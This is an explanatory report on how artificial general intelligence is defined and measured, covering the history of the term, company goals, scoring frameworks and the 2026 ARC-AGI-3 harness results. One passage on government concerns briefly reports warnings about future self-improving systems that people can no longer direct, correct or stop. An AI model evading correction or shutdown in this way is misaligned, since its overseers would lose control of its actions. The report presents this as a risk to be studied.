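# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, how researchers pursue it, and the case for common international rules

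## What artificial general intelligence means and where the goal came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across most or all kinds of cognitive work. Cognitive work is whatever people do mainly with their minds, such as reading, calculating, planning a project, diagnosing a fault or writing a contract. It also includes learning to do things that nobody prepared the system for. Narrow AI does one kind of task, or a small family of them. A spam filter is narrow AI, and so is a program that plays chess. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most cognitive work. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build AGI, and some of them already talk mainly about superintelligence. People in the industry disagree about whether AGI already exists.

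### Breadth and skill

These definitions involve both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does each. People often confuse the two, but they vary separately. A pocket calculator multiplies nine-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do almost nothing else. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have played draughts. An ordinary adult is slow at multiplication and probably poor at chess, but can fill in a tax return, follow a film, comfort a friend and learn to drive.

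Software can also have a broad range of abilities without being very good at most of them. Google DeepMind researchers put ChatGPT and Gemini in this category in 2023, rating them below the median skilled person in most areas, according to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

AGI requires both breadth and skill. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use human abilities as the reference point for both. A calculator that ran ten times faster would be no closer to AGI, because it would still only do arithmetic. A system does not have to do everything to qualify, since no person can, but deciding how much is enough is a hard measurement problem. Today's leading models are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so "human-level" does not describe a single level of ability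 for them.

### From Dartmouth to the retreat

Researchers proposed building what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI) long before the term existed. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their proposal, which introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence", rested on the conjecture that researchers could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The four wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves.

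Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a working program to the Dartmouth meeting in 1956. Their Logic Theorist, written with Cliff Shaw, searched for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and proved 38 of the first 52 in one chapter. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, was more ambitious. It was meant to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge about any particular problem. A user described a starting state, a goal and the permitted moves in symbols. The program compared the current state with the goal and looked for a move that would reduce the difference. If something blocked that move, the program made removing the obstacle a new sub-goal.

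This approach worked on logic exercises and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. It did not work on messier problems, where the number of possible sequences of moves grew too quickly to search, and a person still had to translate each problem into symbols. Simon nevertheless predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

By the early 1970s it was clear that researchers had badly underestimated the difficulty of building human-level AI, and funding agencies pressed them for something useful. A second wave of enthusiasm in the 1980s, built on programs that encoded the rules human experts follow, collapsed in a similar way. Researchers turned to problems with checkable answers and, often, paying customers. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, progress was much greater on specific tasks such as chess, medical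 diagnosis and forecasting, but the resulting systems showed intelligence only within their own domains. This narrower work succeeded scientifically, but it also made "human-level AI" an embarrassing thing to work on, and the few who still wanted it had no agreed word for it.

### Two inventions of one term

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, asked what would happen to the balance of power if machines could run factories and armies. By advanced AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take over almost any phase of industrial or military operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be necessary. They did not have to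 be conscious or to resemble a brain. They had to be able to replace one, whether in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. (When Burnell and colleagues quote this definition they leave out the words "industrial or military", and with them the setting that produced it.)

Gubrud also explained why AGI might be close to superintelligence. A machine that could reason as well as a person would do so without tiring or losing concentration, and would have direct access to fast calculation and databases of fact. He concluded that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably already surpass human capability.

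AI researchers came up with the term separately. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broad, powerful AI under the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel did not love it, but the main rival, "strong AI", implied that existing systems such as Deep Blue were weak, which seemed unfair, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to him only a few years later. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the coinage to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel dates them to around 2002 and 2005.

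In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguished their field from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Unlike Gubrud's definition, theirs requires an AGI to be able to learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created. A machine that arrived with every useful skill already in place might meet Gubrud's definition but would not meet theirs.

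### Neural networks and language models

None of these writers had a working method. Most of the recent progress has come from neural networks, which are mathematical functions containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A network takes in a list of numbers, which might represent the pixels in a picture. Its first layer multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies another simple operation and passes the output to the next layer, which does the same. Programmers use an automatic procedure to set the weights. It starts with random values, runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough repetitions, the network gives good outputs for inputs that were not among its examples.

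A large language model is a neural network, usually with many billions of weights, that is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. To produce an answer, software runs the model on the text so far, adds a continuation to which the model assigns a high probability, and repeats the process. Pretraining matters for AGI because predicting text draws on whatever the text is about. Capturing some chemistry, law or programming helps a model predict the next line of a chemistry paper, a court judgment or a computer program. One network therefore acquires many skills that nobody built in separately, a breadth that the narrow programs lacked.

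### Who says they are building it

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given the most influential definition. Its 2018 charter states that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the systems must act without close supervision and do better than people, whereas other definitions require only that they match people. The comparison covers paid work, including manual jobs such as plumbing and bricklaying as well as office jobs such as accounting, but excludes unpaid work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the term more loosely to mean AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which could equally describe superintelligence.

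Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the mission in April 2026 in *Our principles*. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* included building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals. By 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* had called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while also committing the company to keep building smarter AI.

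Google DeepMind is directly linked to the early AGI movement through Legg, who co-founded the laboratory and is its chief AGI scientist. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the new institute, which Legg directs with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, counts a system as AGI only if it has all the mental abilities of a human brain. Its directors wrote that present systems still fail at some basic tasks and that they expect those gaps to close soon. Their standard is stricter than OpenAI's, because a system could outperform people at most paid jobs, and so meet the charter's test, while still lacking some ordinary human ability that DeepMind's definition requires.

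Other American companies prefer different terms. Rediff (2025) reported that Meta has its Superintelligence Labs and Microsoft has a superintelligence team led by Mustafa Suleyman. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that he found "AGI" imprecise and preferred "powerful AI". METR lists Elon Musk's xAI among the companies that have said they aim to build AGI, along with DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory known for publishing its models' weights. Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese company Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its main goal in AI. Companies in both the United States and China therefore share the ambition, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Some definitions use economic results instead of abilities. METR cites one that sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits and another that sets it at 10% growth in world output.

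### Why the goal concerns governments

Most technology law regulates particular uses. One authority approves medical devices, another certifies aircraft, and each can ask what the product is for. A system that could do most kinds of cognitive work would fall under all of these authorities at once, and its developer could not list its uses beforehand. Its good and bad uses would also rely on the same abilities. METR gives the example of biology, where skills that advance medical research could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. The effect on jobs and wages is harder to predict because it depends on how quickly employers adopt such systems and whether demand for human labour continues once a substitute is plentiful. Economists have not settled either question.

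The breadth of an artificial general intelligence matters more because the system could be copied. A country needs about twenty years to educate another surgeon or engineer. Gubrud pointed out that an intelligent machine could be duplicated without that process, in numbers limited only by manufacturing capacity. This is close to true of neural networks. A trained model is a file of weights that anyone who has it can easily copy, although each running copy still needs chips and electricity.

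He argued that human beings have always limited what industry and armies can do, because they get tired, make mistakes, go home, and sometimes refuse to fight in senseless wars. A fully automated military would remove that restraint. The same reasoning applies to power inside a country, and to companies. Altman describes a possible future in which a handful of firms control superintelligence, and says that OpenAI wants to avoid it. It is also possible that nobody would be in charge. According to Constantin, the directors of the DeepMind Institute name loss of control as a danger in future self-improving systems, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

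A government would find these problems hard to handle alone, because a model running on servers in one country can serve users in almost any other, and a model with public weights can run on any suitable hardware. Competition makes the problems harder. Gubrud expected rivals to feel pressure to move first, and argued that the world would eventually need an integrated international security system that inspected weapons intrusively but left local laws to each nation. Much of his paper concerns molecular factories, which nobody has built, and that part is now dated. But he argued that advanced AI could lead to essentially the same dilemmas without them.

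The companies have worried about racing too. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The promise would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It binds only OpenAI, and OpenAI decides what counts as AGI and how close a rival has come. Eight years later, Altman wrote that he expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

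## How human-level ability is defined and measured

Calling a system human-level requires deciding which people to compare it with, which abilities to test and how to combine the results. Company definitions leave most of these choices open. OpenAI's charter, for instance, compares systems with humans at most paid work but does not say which humans. Researchers have tried to fill in the details, mostly by borrowing from the psychology of human intelligence, and their scores depend heavily on decisions that look minor.

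### A test battery from psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI with at least the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. The group included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics. Their standard is the ability of one such adult, not the combined expertise of all such adults, so an AGI in this sense need not be able to do both a surgeon's job and a tax lawyer's.

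They used Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, to decide which abilities count. Over about a century, psychologists gave large numbers of people many different tests and looked at which scores rose and fell together. If people who remember lists of digits well also tend to remember lists of words well, both tests probably draw on one underlying ability. The theory arranges these abilities in three tiers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones above them and a single general factor at the top. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly, though psychologists still argue about its limitations.

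Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory, made each worth 10% of a total score, and graded OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Component (10 points each) | What an evaluator checks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, writing clearly, correcting errors | 6 | 10 |
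| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding hidden rules, working out what others believe, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, events and procedures from earlier sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
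| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video, reasoning about shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, following rhythm and pitch | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, simple sums, reaction times, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 has what researchers often call a "jagged" ability profile, very strong in some abilities and very weak in others. It got full marks for calculus but none for visual reasoning, which includes picking out which of several shapes is a rotated copy of another. It also got none for adaptation, which is tested by having the test-taker sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, which an evaluator might test by sharing a draft novel and asking the next day how it ended. According to Hendrycks and colleagues,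 the high scores fall where training data is plentiful, and the low ones in basic mental abilities that most people take for granted.

The unevenness is easy to miss in ordinary use because developers work around it. They can give a model a context window (the text and other data it can consider at once) large enough to hold everything it might need to remember. They can also connect it to a search engine so that it looks up facts when its own recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Building memory that lasts after training is a separate research problem.

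Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 when it was archived in August 2026, so the framework has no official score for any later model. Other people can grade newer models because the framework consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may well reach different totals.

An AGI score of 57% means that a system earned 57% of the available points. Unlike an IQ score, it does not place the system relative to people, and it is not based on a sample of adults who took the same tests. The paper describes 100% as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, a standard that many university graduates would presumably not meet.

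### Why the averaging rule matters

The total is an ordinary average, so strengths offset weaknesses point for point. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics, for example, make up for its zero in memory storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning is of little use without storing the results. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero in memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

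Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages known as the generalised mean. For ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, it is:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the pth root of that average. The exponent p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then takes the reciprocal of that average. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score.

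Suppose a system scores 90% in nine abilities and 1% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is about 81%, its geometric mean is about 57%, and its harmonic mean is about 9%. The harmonic mean is so low because it is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. The nine reciprocals of 90 add up to 0.1, while the reciprocal of 1 is 1, so the weak ability counts ten times as much in the sum as the other nine together. A system that scored 81% in every ability would get 81% under all three rules.

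Fourati averages M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1 rather than picking one. The imaginary system above would score about 51%. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The GPT-5 figure is based on an earlier version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, which gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.

The 24% is uncertain because it depends heavily on GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati substitutes one millionth for any zero. GPT-5's reported geometric mean of 16% is largely a product of that substitution. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its geometric mean would be about 39%, and the summary figure would rise from 24% to about 36%. No test of memory is precise enough to justify such a large change from a one-point difference. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract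 puzzles, where versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

The more general criticism is more convincing, and it also applies within the components. GPT-5 earned 6 out of 10 for hearing because it transcribed speech perfectly and spoke fairly well, but it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling apart the sounds that make up words. When Fourati recalculates the score for on-the-spot reasoning with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5 falls from 70% to 19%.

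A system with full marks in all ten components scores 100% whatever p is, but the averaging rule can change any lower score. A claim that a model is halfway to AGI therefore depends on the averaging rule as much as on the test results.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues, whose 2026 framework comes from Google DeepMind, complain that existing efforts to measure AGI do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own scheme has no overall score. It divides cognition into ten faculties, eight of which they treat as building blocks:

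- perception, or taking in information through sight, sound or text
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which covers knowing what one knows and noticing one's own errors
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The list leaves out speed, which makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total score. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

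Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They should keep the tasks private, so that developers cannot train on them, and have an independent party audit the tasks and the results. Next, they give the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to the same tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should match the population's make-up and include only people with at least the equivalent of an upper secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile. Since a model can give different answers to the same question, they also have to report how uncertain each result is.

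On this view, a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings. Fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten. The figure would be only about one in a thousand if the faculties were unrelated, but it is higher because people who are good at one tend to be good at others. Burnell and colleagues also consider a system at the 99th percentile on everything, which hardly any human could match. Even then, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

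The profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems. There seems to be no profile of a real model yet, and researchers have since worked on building the tests. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 public contest to design evaluations for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a set of simple turn-based games for testing executive functions. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and then kept building. In a second group of games, Qwen3-30B found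 a winning match-up on its third turn but spent the next several turns rechecking the losing ones. All five human testers found those games trivial. The contrast is striking, but five testers are far from a representative sample of adults.

In November, Google DeepMind released a test aimed more directly at the uneven ability profile. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as measuring reliability across 544 prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it checks whether leading models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, not just once. An average score can hide this inconsistency. If each attempt is independent, a model with a 95% chance of answering an easy question correctly has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. The launch also included a three-week contest with $50,000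 in prizes for people who find simple tasks that the best models still fail.

### Levels of AGI, and a formula without people

Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and others at Google DeepMind published an earlier scheme, Levels of AGI, in 2023. It rates a system's performance separately from its generality. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Levels of AGI classed Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging general one.

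Because the 2023 scheme compares systems with "skilled adults", a system competent at translating Finnish would have to match the median person who can translate Finnish. The 2026 sample would include almost nobody who can, so a system would need very little skill to beat its median. The newer framework therefore suits abilities that nearly everyone has, such as attention and memory, better than it suits professional expertise. It is also much closer to a usable test, since the 2023 scheme sets out levels without providing a set of tasks to measure them.

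Legg had started from a definition that did not mention people at all. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is an agent, which is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is any world that a computer program could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a stock market. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program. An agent gets a high score by doing well in very many environments, especially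 simple ones.

The formula avoids some problems with human baselines. It treats a person, an octopus and a program alike, and its scale does not stop at the best human, whereas a percentile cannot distinguish a system slightly better than everyone from one that is vastly better. But nobody can use the formula as it stands, because there are infinitely many environments and mathematicians have proved that no program can compute K in every case. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, which the formula does not specify. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this choice can affect the scores so much that the measure is subjective. François Chollet later proposed another definition, based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Researchers who want numbers for current models have mostly returned to human baselines.

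### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

CHC theory groups abilities by correlations among people's scores, and machines' abilities may not group in the same way. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' reading tasks is to supply the missing letter in "do_r". A child who cannot do this probably has trouble reading. GPT-4 scored zero for letters but got full marks for writing. It had trouble with letters because software splits text into chunks before the model processes it, so the model does not receive words letter by letter. A wrong answer on this task therefore has a different cause in GPT-4 than in a child, and does not predict the same difficulties.

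Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, raise a related objection to claims about Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers took this as a step towards a unified theory of human thinking. Da Pelo's team gave a standard decision experiment to other language models, which had no special training on it and were only told how it worked. Some of these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that matching human behaviour is poor evidence that a model works as people do, and they call the mistaken inference the "ascription fallacy".

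Burnell and colleagues answer that they measure what a system can accomplish and take no position on how. That may be enough for an employer or a regulator, since an aeroplane does not need to flap its wings to carry passengers. The objection still applies to prediction, however. Psychologists value a short memory test because, in people, the result helps predict performance elsewhere. If a machine gets the same result by another route, that prediction may not hold. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how scores on each faculty relate to real work. zxsimon makes the same point more bluntly, noting that decades of research link human tests to professional success and that little such research exists for language models. The objection does not refute these measures, but a high score on them is not yet good evidence that a system can do a job.

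Another difficulty is that developers may have trained a model on the test questions or close copies of them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions, or using similar but different ones, to see whether the score drops. Burnell and colleagues' private tasks protect against this problem better, as long as they stay private.

The two groups disagree more sharply about tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its harness, the software around a model that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. They argue that separating the model from everything else is becoming impractical and would not reflect how people use it. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures its searching rather than its memory.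 Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the search as masking a weakness. A system that kept good notes might therefore do well under the first approach and poorly under the second, even though it could do the same things for its user. Testing the whole system seems better for judging what a product can do now, while Hendrycks and colleagues' approach seems better for working out where it will fail.

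### Weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every component 10% to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score about 51% if memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine components shared the rest equally, but 74% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40%. The weights within components also matter. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, and a quarter as much as transcribing speech.

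Their reply is to publish the whole profile and treat the total as a convenience, which is sensible. Burnell and colleagues leave the total out entirely. But judging a system from its profile still involves weighting the faculties. Anyone who requires a system to pass the human median on all ten faculties is in effect using the strictest of Fourati's averages, which equals the lowest score. How demanding this rule is depends on how finely the list is divided. Splitting memory into storage and retrieval, for instance, adds another way to fail. Legg and Hutter's formula has a similar problem because it derives its weights from simplicity, which depends on the choice of programming language.

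### Whether bodily skills should count

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. A paralysed person has not lost their general intelligence, so it would be odd to give a program a lower score for lacking a body. The Levels of AGI scheme likewise defined generality in terms of non-physical tasks.

The argument for counting physical skills is that controlling a body is work for the brain. Catching a ball or threading a needle requires judging distances, predicting motion and correcting errors within a fraction of a second, and an AI that could do none of this would lack abilities that nearly every human brain has. Burnell and colleagues list motor control, of a body or of robotic parts, as a form of generation. They do not cover touch and smell in detail, however, and say that a system may not need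 every sense to behave intelligently. Even Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery includes some of the thinking that movement requires, such as choosing the path a zip must follow to close a suitcase.

Much of this disagreement is about what the measurement is for. A test of whether a machine has a human range of mental abilities can reasonably leave out physical skills, but an estimate of how much paid work it could take over has to include them, because so much of that work is physical. Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out of their AGI scale, so a model could score 100% and still be unable to repair a leaking pipe. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks.

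## Learning unfamiliar tasks, and the claims of September 2026 that AGI has arrived

The tests in the previous section mostly measure what a system can already do. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, thinks skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either by writing the solution into the program or by supplying enough training examples. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

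In simplified form, his measure is an average over many tasks:

Intelligence = average of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty is greater when the task is less like anything the system has met before. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 hours of play and the other after 1,000. The faster learner scores higher, unless its programmers gave it knowledge of the game, because built-in knowledge counts in the denominator along with practice. Chollet's exact version measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, so nobody can calculate it. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem.

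He therefore made a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that education gives little advantage. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

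Language models did badly on the first version of ARC-AGI for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. Chollet and Mike Knoop, who run the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, followed with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle in it, while the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

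### Games without instructions

Both of those tests provide all the necessary information at the start, but ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, requires the test-taker to find it. The test consists of simple video games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the software sends the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player isn't told what the shapes are, what the actions do or what counts as winning. The player has to try something, see what changes, guess the rules and the goal, and use that knowledge in later, harder levels.

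ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If that median is 40, a system that finishes in 30 actions beats the baseline. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

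Counting actions applies Chollet's definition, because each action gives the program a little more experience with the game. A program that finds the solution after thousands of random moves has learned inefficiently and gets little credit. The score does not include financial cost. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run through the hidden set of games cost almost $19,000.

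When the test came out, ARC Prize (2026) announced: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would score 100%. Some testers failed to finish levels, and by definition about half of those who did finish needed at least as many actions as the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

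### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC Prize's benchmark in the spring of 2026. Zeng and colleagues put the best verified score at the benchmark's launch at 0.51%, a little higher than ARC Prize's figure, and OpenAI reports 0.4% for GPT-5.5. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

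Other companies caught up within weeks. The table combines ARC Prize's results with Standard-harness scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date listed (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

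Gemini 4 Carbon, listed on 10 November, scored 99.1%. Models outside the leading group have improved much less. In October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 5.8% on the games. In November Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule from worked examples without being able to explore an environment that has none.

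### What each harness lets the model keep

A language model has information from an earlier request only if the harness sends it again. Current models also write out private reasoning before they answer, which the harness can keep or discard.

OpenAI found Sol's low score puzzling and investigated it in July. The harness that ARC Prize was then using deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol received a list of its past moves with brief notes, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces old material with a summary when the record gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth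 as much text.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction in long games.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. (With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2%, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why that beat the low setting.) With the Provider Adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, probably because a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to repeat the same deductions on every move. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used roughly half as many tokens, the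 pieces of text a model reads and writes.

OpenAI argues for the higher figure on the grounds that its models train and work with their reasoning retained, so deleting it measures a handicap that no customer would impose. ARC Prize thinks the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Burnell and Hendrycks disagree in a similar way over whether to test a model together with its tools. The 99.9% seems the better estimate of how well Astra learns a new game in one sitting. The 62.7% shows that Astra is not very good at deciding which of its discoveries to write down, a skill needed for any job too long to fit in a model's context window.

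The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because most of the improvement came from the model. With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on the public games in July, and with ARC Prize's own harness the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

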